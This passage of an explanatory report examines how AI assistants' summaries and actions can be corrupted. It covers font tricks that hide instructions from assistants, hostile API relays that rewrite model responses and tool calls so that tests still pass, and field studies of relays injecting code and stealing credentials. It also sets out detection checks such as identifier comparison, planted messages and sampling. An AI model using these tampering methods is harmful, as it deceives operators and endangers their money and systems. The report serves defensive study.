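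LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, whether the page was safe. None recognised the danger, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps. The trick itself wasn't new. *PP3D* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulative web pages, reports that attackers often use custom fonts to evade software that searches for suspicious words.

LayerX's claim that the method can compromise every AI system on the market goes well beyond its test. In December 2025, LayerX tried one page on assistants that read a page's code without rendering it. An assistant that looks at a screenshot might be able to read the real instructions.

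Most vendors rejected the report. According to LayerX's table of their replies, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Perplexity and the maker of the Dia browser closed it within three days. Several called it out of scope, and Perplexity described it as a known limitation of language models. Google first gave it high priority, then closed it on 27 January 2026 because the attack relied too heavily on social engineering, or tricking a person into acting. Microsoft accepted it, and LayerX says Microsoft alone fully addressed the problem, although the table gives no closing date for that case. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience on 18 March.

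The user does have to carry out the instructions, as Google says, but this user was suspicious enough to ask for a second opinion, and the assistant's answer removed the suspicion. LayerX recommends that assistants compare a page's stored text with its appearance, and that they avoid calling a page safe if they can't make that comparison. The second recommendation would take little effort to follow. A user can also ask the assistant to repeat the exact steps it has just approved, which it probably couldn't do if it had access only to the stored text.

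### Who is harmed

Someone who can compare the file with the assistant's answer will usually catch a false number. If the spreadsheet shows $1,000 and the summary says $1 million, the reader can see that something is wrong without knowing about number formats. A missing warning, such as the pump manual's pressure limit, is harder to catch even when the reader has both the file and the answer.

The danger is greater when one person looks at the file and another acts on the assistant's answer. Suppose a partner in the building firm opens a contract from a new supplier, finds the terms acceptable and forwards it to the bookkeeper, whose assistant summarises it with the obligations reversed. The bookkeeper trusts the summary partly because the partner has read the contract. Li points out that this separation already exists in job applications, where some applicants hide text in their CVs that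 only the screening software reads. If a company adds a misleading file to a searchable document collection, the file can also affect answers to people who don't know it exists.

Some of this harm can happen without an attacker. If Harrow Timber prints "We never change our bank details by email" in the footer of its invoices, an extractor that skips footers will drop the sentence from every one. The bookkeeper can avoid missing it by opening the invoice, which is worth doing whenever a payment depends on it. If the assistant has to read a file, exporting it to PDF on the firm's own computer first would probably help, because Excel and Word write the displayed numbers and the footers into the PDF. None of these studies measured how well that works.

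## What can a relay between the assistant and its model change?

Whoever controls a relay between the assistant and its model can change both the text sent to the model and the model's answer. Exporting an invoice to PDF may help the assistant extract the right text, but it doesn't prevent these changes. Experiments with coding agents show that such edits work and that the software's tests often still pass. Field tests also found a few commercial relays rewriting commands. None of these studies looked for a relay that edits what an operator reads, although such edits should be easier to make.

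### Why people use relays

A relay lets one program use models from many companies through a single account. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the largest field study of relays, lists the usual reasons for using one: switching to another model when one fails, spreading the load, cutting costs and managing one key instead of several. Relays also sell access in regions where the official services are restricted or expensive. They range from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services to anonymous sellers on Taobao, the Chinese marketplace.

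Many assistants make it easy to add a relay. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. Letting users choose where the program sends its requests made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those (92%) accepted the user's own key or a custom address. The paper's abstract gives roughly 88%. Neither figure measures how many people use a relay.

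The bookkeeper may be using a relay without knowing it, because the assistant's developer may have chosen one to save money. Relays can also form chains. In one example from the commentary, a developer buys access from a Taobao reseller, who gets it from a larger aggregator. The aggregator sends requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company running the model. The developer's settings show only the reseller's address, but all four can read and change the traffic.

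### Why encryption doesn't prevent editing

The assistant's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a new one to the model provider. The relay holds the request in plain text because it has to read at least the name of the model to route the request. The answer comes back through the same two connections, so the relay holds it in plain text too.

Network attackers normally have to break the encryption or forge a certificate to get between an assistant and its model. A relay's owner needs to do neither, because the assistant is configured to send its requests to the relay. The assistant checks that it has reached the right relay, but not what the relay does next. As Luo and colleagues put it, the user agreed to let the relay read the traffic but never agreed to let it change anything, and current systems don't enforce that distinction.

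For the bookkeeper's digest, the relay's simplest edit is to delete the bank's email from the request. The model then accurately summarizes what it received, and no examination of the model would find anything wrong.

### The text and the command

When an assistant can act as well as write, the model's response has two parts, which Luo and colleagues write as a pair, r = (x, c). A person reads the text x, and the assistant's software executes the command c, such as a call to a payment tool with an amount and an account number. Both are in the same message, but the software executes c without checking that it agrees with x.

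Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to prepare the payment to Harrow Timber, and the model correctly saves a draft and warns about the changed account number. The relay can alter the action, the warning, or both.

| What the relay changes | What the bookkeeper reads | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Payment saved as a draft. The account number changed last night, so check it first. | Saves a draft |
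| The text x | Payment saved as a draft. Ready to approve. | Saves a draft |
| The command c | Payment saved as a draft. The account number changed last night, so check it first. | Sends the payment |
| Both | Payment sent as usual. | Sends the payment |

If the relay changes x, the text the bookkeeper reads, the attack works only if the bookkeeper then makes the mistake. The assistant still does exactly what the model decided, so a log of its actions looks normal. If the relay changes c, the commands the assistant carries out, the assistant can move the money without the bookkeeper, who may read the warning and go to the bank's website after the money has gone.

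Luo and colleagues studied changes to the command c. If c′ is the altered command and r′ the altered response, their attack succeeds when exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r). That is, the assistant does something different, but everything a person inspects afterwards looks much the same. The software treats any command it receives as the model's output and runs it if the format is valid. This is reasonable on a direct connection, but a relay can replace the command before it arrives.

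A thief who wants to falsify the digest has the opposite aim, to keep the actions the same and change what the operator sees. Apart from routine commands to fetch the mail, a digest is all text for the operator to read. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, but it should be easier than what they did. An altered command has to fit the format a tool expects and still do something useful to the attacker, whereas any five plausible lines will pass as a digest.

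### The tampering experiment

Luo and colleagues set up their own relay with popular open-source relay software and used it to alter the work of coding agents assigned to fix real bugs in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agents ran on three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that anyone can download (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). After the model wrote an edit to the code, the relay changed it to add a security flaw. The researchers tested for the flaw with a hidden security check that the developer would not have had.

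The experiment started with 18 Django bugs. In 12 of them, the researchers could reliably force an insecure edit into the fix, which gave 60 instances across the five models. The code failed the hidden security check in 69.0% of the tampered instances, compared with 10.5% without tampering, since the models sometimes write insecure code on their own. The 69.0% figure leaves out the other six bugs, which makes the attack look more general than it was. If all six count as failures for the attacker, the rate falls to about 46%.

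A larger test used APPS, a collection of programming problems, with 100 problems for each model. Among the solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% (about 311 of 312) carried the security downgrade. None of the untampered solutions did. The 99.7% excludes tasks where the agent failed to produce a working program. The attack succeeded on 72.6% of all tasks.

The tests passed because they checked whether the program worked, not whether it was secure. In one Django case, the bug involved how web pages handle text from untrusted visitors. The model wrote a correct fix, but the relay changed a nearby line so that the site treated visitors' text as safe instead of neutralising it. An attacker could then have run code in other visitors' browsers. The page still displayed ordinary text properly, so every test passed, and the coding agent Claude Code reported a verified fix. The result was the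 same with all five models. Luo and colleagues call this "False-Green Verification", after the green mark beside a passing test.

The published figures don't show how often tampered fixes on Django were insecure but still passed the public tests. The paper's introduction says the tests still passed in the 69.0% of cases that were insecure, but only 51.7% of the tampered instances passed them. Somewhere between 21% and 52% of the instances were therefore both insecure and passing. The paper's text and table also give different pass rates for untampered fixes, 61.0% in one and 58.1% in the other, so tampering lowered the pass rate by either nine or six percentage points. Neither 61.0% nor 58.1% corresponds to a whole number out of 60, so some runs may be missing from the totals. The discrepancy makes little difference to the security result, where the gap is 58.5 points.

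Luo and colleagues also claim that nothing a developer routinely looks at would reveal the change. That is too strong, because the insecure line appears in the diff (the list of edits), where a reviewer who knows Django well might notice it. The experiment involved no human reviewers, so it can't show how many would. A bookkeeper would have a harder time spotting a change, because a digest comes with no list of what the relay changed.

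The attack also worked outside programming. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in areas such as banking, office work and travel, tampering made the agent carry out the attacker's action in 72.5% of cases. The agent still completed the user's own task in 50.3% of cases, compared with 11.4% under ordinary prompt injection, so the user would have had less reason to suspect anything. Luo and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the two methods. Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, while a relay changes the response after the model has produced it.

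For the same reason, training a model to resist manipulation doesn't help. Defences inside the agent did little better. CaMeL, which controls the agent's actions, limited the attack to about 15% of cases, but the rate rose to 50.1% once the researchers adapted the relay to it. CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 87.2%, with no attack or defence, to 37.9%. Detectors that searched the altered code for suspicious content caught at most 30% of the changes on APPS and 9% on Django, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%.

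The researchers used their own relay, and each headline rate comes from a single run, so the experiment shows what a hostile relay could do but doesn't measure how many relays are hostile.

### What agents do with an altered command

A command that reaches the assistant might still not run, because many agents have permission settings or a second model that reviews risky actions. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether these safeguards stop a relay. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each to run hostile code, introduce bugs, steal private data and add compromised software packages. Their relay inserted one call into each run of four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) working on three real programming tasks.

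No agent blocked any of the injected calls. Each configuration received 1,200 of them, and the result was the same in all ten permission settings tested and for all four ways of altering the response. In one run, an agent assigned to fix a false alarm in a code checker downloaded a script from an unrelated server and ran it without any review.

The relay could get around some settings that looked protective. Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent is only supposed to read files, but Fu and colleagues found that this restriction was only an instruction to the model. The relay's command never went through the model, so it ran anyway. Several agents could also ask a model to review an action before taking it, but those requests went through the same relay, which could tamper with them too. The engineers at Natanz had a similar problem because their screens and alarms depended on the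 same false readings.

Fu and colleagues then sent the review requests directly to the model provider. This blocked 39% to 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and the kind of edit. A fixed list of permitted web domains and software packages blocked 31% to 44%. Both measures also interfered with legitimate work. About half of what the least selective reviewer blocked was harmless. Changes to existing files didn't trigger a review in the experiment.

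The injections had little effect on the agents' ordinary work. Across four models, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, and runs became slightly longer. Someone who judged the agent by whether it finished the job would probably not have noticed the injection.

These results don't cover an operator who approves every action. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default setting because it repeatedly prompts a person for permission, and they wanted to measure automatic behaviour. A permission prompt could help if it displays the command itself. If the prompt for Harrow Timber's payment shows the account number from c, the bookkeeper can compare it with an old invoice. A prompt that shows the model's description of the payment would only repeat x, which the relay may also have changed. The study also used only three tasks, with one attempt at each combination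 of task and malicious call.

### What the field measurements found

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu (a second-hand marketplace) and Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent to each relay, ran every command the relay returned in a sealed test environment, and watched for suspicious connections or file changes.

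*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that nine relays injected malicious code, one paid and eight free. A relay counted only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control. The researchers also planted fake credentials in the traffic. Somebody later used Amazon cloud credentials that had passed through 17 of the free relays, and one relay drained a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

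Short tests would have missed two of the nine relays. One began injecting only after 50 requests, and the other acted only in certain sessions where the agent ran commands without asking for approval. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other relays may have had triggers their tests never set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

An honest relay can also pass traffic to a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other relay operators' traffic came through them, two billion tokens in all (tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text). The traffic included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking anyone, so a relay could have made it run a harmful command with a simple change. The people running the sessions could not see that their traffic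 was passing through a stranger's machine.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The researchers requested code and setup instructions through the relays and screened the responses for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded content. Two of the researchers reviewed whatever the screening flagged and confirmed no injections in 1,686 responses in the first round or in 1,646 responses 11 to 18 days later.

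Four relays returned tool calls that the request had disabled. The official services never did this. There were 30 such calls in the first round, 24 of them from one relay, and none in the second. The calls were to a dummy tool that did nothing, and the researchers didn't execute them. The relays may have altered the responses, but the models behind them may also have ignored the setting, or the relays may have made mistakes when converting between formats.

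The same study also found signs that relays may alter requests on the way to the model. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. One question came to 36 tokens officially and about 4,400 at three of the relays. A fixed surplus like that could come from hidden standing instructions that the relay adds to every request, or from inflated token counts, and Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which. Extra instructions aren't necessarily hostile, since some relays wrap requests in text meant for coding tools, but they could still affect what a model includes in a summary. In the first round, answers to factual and reasoning questions at nine of the 20 relays also differed measurably from the official service's. One possible explanation is that those relays substituted a cheaper model.

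### Why there is no single prevalence figure

Nine out of 428 is 2.1%, which isn't directly comparable to Wu and colleagues' zero because the two studies measured different things in different places.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | 28 paid and 400 free | 20 |
| Where they found them | Marketplaces and public communities, mostly Chinese-language | Chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches |
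| What they sent | Tasks for a working coding agent, with planted credentials | Separate requests for code and setup advice |
| What they did with returned commands | Executed them in a sealed environment | Inspected them without executing them |
| Confirmed injections | 9 relays | None in 3,332 responses |

Neither sample was random. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary on Liu and colleagues' study, points out that the study drew on the part of the market most likely to have problems. Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which would have excluded many sellers in that part of the market. Companies using a large cloud provider's relay are poorly represented in both samples.

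Wu and colleagues also sent no credentials, ran no tools and held no long conversations, so their requests would not have triggered a relay that acts only when an agent is working without supervision. They say that their result is compatible with the attacks found elsewhere, and that nobody should pool the rates.

The studies also count in different units. Wu and colleagues calculate that the true share of responses with a confirmable injection is probably below 0.09%, if the responses are independent of one another. But their thousands of responses came from only 20 relays. Even if those relays had been a random sample, finding none that injected code would be consistent with a true rate as high as 14% of relays. The studies' results don't conflict, because if 2.1% of relays inject code, as the larger study found, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two times in three.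 The larger study's estimate for paid relays is also imprecise, since one in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to 18%.

The number of relays is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk. *The Cost of Proxies* mentions Taobao sellers with more than 30,000 repeat purchases, and one such seller could put more people at risk than hundreds of free relays that hardly anyone uses.

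The studies leave a more basic gap for the bookkeeper. Liu and colleagues looked for altered commands and misused credentials, while Wu and colleagues screened for dangerous content and compared answers to test questions. A relay that quietly dropped the bank's warning from a digest would have passed the injection checks in both studies, because the remaining text would contain no command, suspicious address or malicious package. The evidence so far is therefore almost no help in estimating how often relays change x to mislead people. Most dishonest operators may prefer to steal credentials and hijack machines, since these are worth money immediately, but that is a guess about motives.

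The surest protection against a hostile relay is to connect directly to the model provider, which leaves no intermediary to edit the messages. A direct connection does not protect against hostile emails, misread files or an intruder in the assistant. If a relay is unavoidable, Luo and colleagues propose that providers sign their commands, while *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the relay inside attested hardware. In the meantime, the bookkeeper can ask the assistant's developer which companies handle the firm's mail on its way to the model, though a developer who bought access from a reseller may not know all of them.

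## Which checks reveal missing or changed messages?

A check on the digest is of little use if it runs through the component it is meant to check. If a relay has removed the bank's warning, asking the assistant what is missing sends the question through the same relay. An ordinary mail program on the bookkeeper's phone gets the 40 messages directly from the mail provider, so it would still show the warning.

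How independent a check is depends on where the attacker is. A mail program on the office computer bypasses the relay, but an intruder who has escaped from the assistant's environment onto that computer could change what the program shows. Checking mail on the phone avoids both the relay and the office computer, but a thief who has the mailbox password can delete the warning from the server. The bookkeeper would then need a source outside the mailbox, such as the bank, called on a number from an old statement.

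Two checks can also share a weakness without sharing any software, because the same cover story may deceive models from different companies. The result of a check also has to reach the operator without going through the assistant. Otherwise, if a script detects a missing message, the attacker can remove its report.

### Comparing the digest with the mail server

Emails normally carry an identifier, and the mail server keeps its own list of what has arrived. A short script on another machine, with its own read-only login, can fetch the night's list. The assistant then has to give the identifier of every message, either beside a line of the digest or in a list of messages left out. A message is missing if its identifier is on the server's list but the assistant gave no account of it, and any identifier the assistant gives that isn't on the server's list is invented.

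For the faithful digest, both sets have 40 members. If an intruder's code drops the bank's message before the model reads it, A has 39 and the script can identify the missing one. But a careful attacker would add that message's identifier to the left-out list, making the sets match again. The script should therefore also print the sender and subject of each left-out message, using the server's copy. The bookkeeper then has to read through the printout, which is close to reading the inbox itself. This takes a minute or two for 35 messages, but a security team with thousands of alerts couldn't check them all and would have to limit the printout to a few important senders.

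Comparing message identifiers doesn't catch alteration, because the false line "account details for Harrow Timber are up to date" has the right identifier. It catches a fabricated item only if the attacker hasn't given it a genuine identifier. It also misses messages deleted from the server. Many servers number messages as they arrive, so a gap can point to a deletion, but ordinary filing leaves gaps too. Only a cryptographic sequence check would give firmer evidence.

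A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. *EmailBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for email agents, includes a run with no attacker in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to sort an inbox by priority and stopped partway. Its final answer was "Let me continue getting all inbox messages:" and omitted the required count. Requiring a count in every digest is an easy way to expose failures like this one, though an attacker who controls the output can write any number.

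Ordinary code should compare the lists of identifiers, because a few lines of it can do so without errors, while language models are bad at spotting what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both overlooked gaps and false reports, and none scored above 40% on changes to computer code. When three of the models had to find added lines instead, they scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Newer models may well do better.

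The models generally did worse when fewer items were missing, so they may be poorly suited to finding a single lost email. They did 35.7% better on average when the researchers put a marker in each gap. The bookkeeper doesn't know in advance where a gap will be, but a form with 40 numbered slots should have a similar effect, because a dropped message leaves an empty slot.

### Quotations and links

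To catch an alteration, a person or program has to compare the digest with the original messages. The digest can quote a sentence from each message and give the message's identifier, and a separate program can then fetch the original and search for that exact sentence. A quotation saying that Harrow Timber's details are up to date would fail this check because the bank never wrote it. A quotation from the invented Harrow Timber email would also fail, whichever identifier the attacker gave it.

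The program has to ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, or it will raise constant false alarms. It should also use a different extractor from the assistant's, or a sentence hidden in an attachment could appear in both copies and pass the check.

An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. "Account number for Harrow Timber changed at 02:14" sounds routine without the next sentence, which asks the customer to call if they didn't make the change. An attacker can also put a genuine quotation beside a false explanation. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific evidence for any judgement that an event is harmless, and that the interface track where each piece of text came from. The origin matters because the model might cite the attacker's own words. A reassurance about the new account number would be much less convincing to the bookkeeper if a label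 in the digest showed that it came from an outside address at 02:20.

Links to the originals are simpler to build, but they work only if the operator opens them and makes the comparison. Like citations, they don't reveal omissions. An attacker who controls the digest can also point a link at a forged copy. Having the bookkeeper's mail program find the message by its identifier is safer, because a tampered identifier could bring up the wrong email but not one that doesn't exist.

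### A second reader

Exact comparison can't show whether one of the 35 left-out messages should have been in the digest. A second model could read all 40 and make its own selection. Ideally it would come from a different provider, fetch the mail with its own login and choose before seeing the first digest. But two uncompromised assistants will often pick different messages, so comparing their digests directly would produce many false alarms.

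Most of the evidence on finding omissions comes from medicine, where they are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements.

Asking a second model whether anything is missing doesn't work well. When the eight checkers that Fox and colleagues tested judged notes one at a time, as they would in practice, none flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. Neither rewording the question nor taking votes fixed this. It worked better to have the model first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. With a separate check for every fact, this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version that did everything in one request caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged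 6.2%. Both versions failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

For the bookkeeper, the second model could answer a few fixed questions about each message, such as whether it reports a change to an account, a payment or a password. Ordinary code could then check that every message that received a "yes" appears in the digest. As in the map-reduce design, the model should read each message in a separate request.

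Lin and colleagues use doctors' past decisions to work out which facts matter. They trained their program, OmitEHR, on hospital records to predict which sentences doctors would include in their summaries. For a new patient, it selects the 100 sentences most likely to belong in a summary, and a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers them. This took 18 to 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

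Two clinicians reviewed the program's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the candidates as meaningful omissions, but both confirmed only 28.4%, so importance is partly a matter of opinion. Lin and colleagues didn't measure how many omissions the program missed, and they didn't include harmless decoys to test how readily the clinicians agreed with a suggestion. A similar program could learn from the emails a bookkeeper has acted on, but it might rank a warning low if the bookkeeper has never received one like it.

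Finding omissions also takes more reading than finding false statements. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that highlights possible errors in five kinds of medical summary. The system caught 83% to 95% of unsupported statements by flagging 8% to 24% of the summary's sentences. To find 89% to 92% of the omissions, it had to highlight 26% to 72% of the sentences in the source, which is usually much longer. If the same shares applied to emails, the bookkeeper would have to open 11 to 29 of the 40. The figures for unsupported statements may also be hard to match elsewhere. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on real conversations, without extra training, and concluded that they weren't reliable enough at detecting hallucinations.

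In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the highlighting raised the share of omissions covered from 50.4% to 79.0% without adding to the review time, although the share that clinicians themselves found rose only to 60.3%. The system also has a statistical guarantee that limits the average share of omissions it leaves unhighlighted, assuming new documents resemble the ones used to set its thresholds. An attacker can write an email unlike any of those documents, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks.

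*COVERAGE-TRACE* describes a way to check whether a summary includes a particular fact that the operator can name. The method changes that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much the change lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the original summary. The probability should fall more if the summary includes the fact. Given a complete summary and an incomplete one, the method ranked them correctly 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best method that didn't alter the source. Its accuracy fell to about 60% after the researchers adjusted for the effect of harmless rewording. For something as predictable as a bank warning, a fixed rule that always displays the message is simpler and more reliable.

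None of these medical tests included an attacker. A hostile email reaches both readers, and if they use the same model, they may well make the same mistake. A second reader is more useful against tampering by a relay or by an intruder in the assistant, as long as it doesn't depend on that relay or assistant.

### Planted messages

The bookkeeper's business partner could occasionally send a harmless message that ought to appear in the digest, then check whether it does. This tests the whole route from mailbox to screen, so it would expose a broken extractor or a false memory that filters out bank notices.

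If a fault hides a share q of such messages, m planted messages will all get through with probability (1 − q)^m. If it hides one in five, ten planted messages would reveal the problem 89% of the time. The bookkeeper can also use these tests to measure how often the assistant drops important messages without any attack, and needs to know this before treating one omission as suspicious.

An attacker who hides only one particular warning will leave the planted messages alone. For example, a filter that looks for the bank's address would ignore a message from the partner. The attacker might also recognise the planted messages, especially if they all come from the same address or contain the word "test". If the bank sends a notice when a payee is added or removed, the bookkeeper could run a more realistic test by adding a payee and then removing it. The list of tests should stay out of the mailbox,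 and a planted message must be harmless if the assistant acts on it.

Planted messages don't reveal whether the assistant invents messages when it reports on the real mailbox. To check for this, the partner could run the assistant on a test mailbox whose contents are all known, so any extra message it reports must be invented. But an attacker may not bother to tamper with a test mailbox.

### Opening originals at random

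If the bookkeeper opens each original with probability p, and an attacker has altered k messages, the chance of missing every altered message is (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, the bookkeeper opens about two messages a night.

| Altered messages (k) | Chance of missing all at p = 0.05 | Chance of opening at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 45 | 10% | 90% |

Sampling is therefore better at catching repeated changes than a single decisive one. An attacker who alters one message every working day has a 64% chance of being caught within four weeks. But the thief needs to hide only one warning on one morning, and the bookkeeper would have to read 36 of the 40 messages to have a 90% chance of opening that one.

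These figures apply only if anyone who opens an altered message notices the difference. If the bookkeeper notices only half the time, about as often as unaided clinicians found omissions in Bedi and colleagues' study, the chance of missing all twenty rises from 36% to 60%.

The bookkeeper must choose the sample without the assistant's help, because an attacker who controls the choice can avoid the altered messages. Checking sampled mailbox messages against the digest can reveal alterations and omissions, but not fabrications, because an invented message has no original in the mailbox to sample. To find fabrications, the bookkeeper can look in the mailbox for the originals of sampled digest lines, which can also reveal alterations but not omissions.

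Sampling can favor some kinds of messages over others. If three of the 40 messages concern money, opening all three and one or two others takes little longer than opening two at random. The bookkeeper can choose which to open by looking at the sender and subject in the ordinary mail program.

### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker has altered one of 10,000 messages, and a detector catches 90% of altered messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it would raise 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms would be true.

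Whether that is tolerable depends on the volume of mail. The building firm takes 250 nights to receive 10,000 messages, so the bookkeeper would get a false alarm every two or three days. That is reasonable if checking one means opening one email. A company that handles 10,000 messages a day would get 100 false alarms daily, and its staff would probably start dismissing them. HAT-Lab suggests that warnings can make people more trusting when they don't see what is wrong.

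The detector's alarms are more reliable when it checks only a small group of risky messages. If the altered message is among 100 that concern payments, and the detector checks only those, nearly half of its alarms would be true. Alternatively, the detector could check every message, and a second detector with the same error rates could recheck the ones it flags. About 45% of the remaining alarms would then be true. That figure assumes the two detectors make their mistakes independently, but two models that read the same text may not.

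The same calculation applies to the fact-by-fact check on clinical notes. If one note in ten had an omission of the kind Fox and colleagues tested, about half the alarms would be correct. If only one note in 10,000 did, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct. A check that works for routine quality control can therefore be nearly useless for finding a rare attack.

### Testing a relay's answers

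The assistant's developer can test a relay by sending the same requests to it and to the official service, then comparing the answers. A model's answers vary even when nobody interferes, so the developer needs many answers from each service and a statistical test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. With the usual 5% threshold, the test should wrongly flag a relay that changes nothing about one time in 20, provided the two services otherwise work the same way.

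Luo and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to their own hostile relay. It flagged 90.0% of runs in which the relay changed the request, but only 54.2% of runs in which the relay changed the response and had the same model rewrite the surrounding text to disguise the edit. The second result contradicts the paper's claim that disguised responses are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones, because the test would then have flagged only about 5% of them.

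The disguise also needs an extra call to the model, which roughly doubles the number of tokens used on that turn. A developer who pays the provider directly could spot the increase on the bill, but a relay that does its own billing could hide it. The extra call also adds a delay, but this is a weaker sign because 74% of it fell within the normal variation in response times.

Wu and colleagues compared how often each side answered their test questions correctly, and tried this method on simulated relays that replaced some answers with a cheaper model's. The test flagged every simulated relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with Claude Haiku 4.5's. When the substitute was the more closely related GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged only 4.0% of relays that replaced a quarter of the answers and 77.7% of those that replaced half. These rates are probably optimistic, since the researchers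 chose the questions partly because the cheaper models got them wrong.

One round of testing isn't enough. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model, seven had gained or lost a flag. They didn't run the same retest on the official services, so some of those changes may be noise. A relay may also detect test questions and leave those answers unaltered.

The bookkeeper's larger problem is that a relay could edit one digest a year and pass along the answer to every test question unchanged. If the bookkeeper suspects a particular digest, the developer can send its 40 messages to the model ten times through the relay and ten times directly. The wording will differ from run to run, but the identifiers show which messages each digest contains. If the bank's warning appears in every direct run and never through the relay, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Ten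 normal results through the relay would prove much less, because the relay may have stopped interfering.

### Logs beyond the assistant's reach

Logs usually reveal a manipulation only afterwards, but they can show where it happened. Four records would be enough to trace the bank's warning: the mail provider's list of messages, the assistant's copy of the request it sent, the model provider's copy of the request it received, and the model provider's copy of the answer it returned. If the warning is in the mail provider's list but not in the assistant's request, it was lost in the assistant or the extractor. If the assistant sent it but the model provider didn't receive it, the relay probably removed it. If it reached the model but isn't in the answer, the cause was either the model's own judgement or a hostile message.

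If the assistant's log is stored on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes, an intruder can't alter earlier entries but can still add false ones. Records kept by the mail provider and the model provider are better evidence because the assistant doesn't write them, but not every provider gives customers records this detailed.

Full logs also create another copy of the firm's mail that someone could steal. The assistant could instead store a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Comparing hashes shows whether two copies are identical, but not what changed.

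### What each check catches

Comparing identifiers and opening every message about money would protect the building firm from most of the danger and take little effort. The other checks matter more as mail volume grows.

| Check | Omission | Alteration | Fabrication | Cost | Required independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing identifiers with the server | Finds unaccounted messages, but not bad choices about what to leave out | No | Only without a genuine identifier | Low after setup | Separate login and machine, results sent outside the assistant |
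| Re-fetching quotations | No | Yes, except selective quotation | Yes, if every item needs a quotation | Low after setup | Separate login and extractor |
| Links to originals | No | If the operator opens them | If the operator opens them | Operator's time | The mail program must find the original |
| Second model | Sometimes | Often | Often | Cents per digest, plus false alarms | Different provider, login and route |
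| Planted messages | Broad filtering, rarely a single target | Broad changes only | Only in a test mailbox | A few minutes per test | The attacker must not recognise the tests |
| Random originals | Campaigns, rarely a single message | Campaigns, rarely a single message | No, unless the sample comes from the digest | Operator's time | Selection and reading outside the assistant |
| Statistical tests of a relay | Only if the relay interferes often | Only if the relay interferes often | Only if the relay interferes often | Many paid requests | Direct access to the official service |
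| External logs | Usually afterwards | Usually afterwards | Usually afterwards | Storage and privacy risk | Records the attacker can neither write nor change |

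## What can signatures and secure hardware guarantee?

Comparing the digest with the mail server's list works only if the server's copy is right. A digital signature lets someone check a message without trusting the server that stored it. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a value from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can test whether the value fits the text. If someone has changed even one digit of an account number, the test fails.

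The bookkeeper wants four guarantees about the digest: who produced the information, that nobody changed it, that nothing is missing, and that the summary is faithful to the messages. Signatures can give the first two, and numbering the messages can give part of the third. No signature or secure chip can guarantee a faithful summary, because that depends on what the messages mean. If the thief's cover story leads the model to describe the bank's warning as routine, the model provider could still put a valid signature on the false digest.

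### Email signatures

Much email already carries a signature under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The bank's outgoing mail server hashes the warning's body, signs that hash together with chosen header lines such as the sender and subject, and attaches the signature. The firm's mail provider looks up the bank's public key in the internet's domain name system, checks the signature and records the result in the message's header. This happens between servers, so the bookkeeper may never see it.

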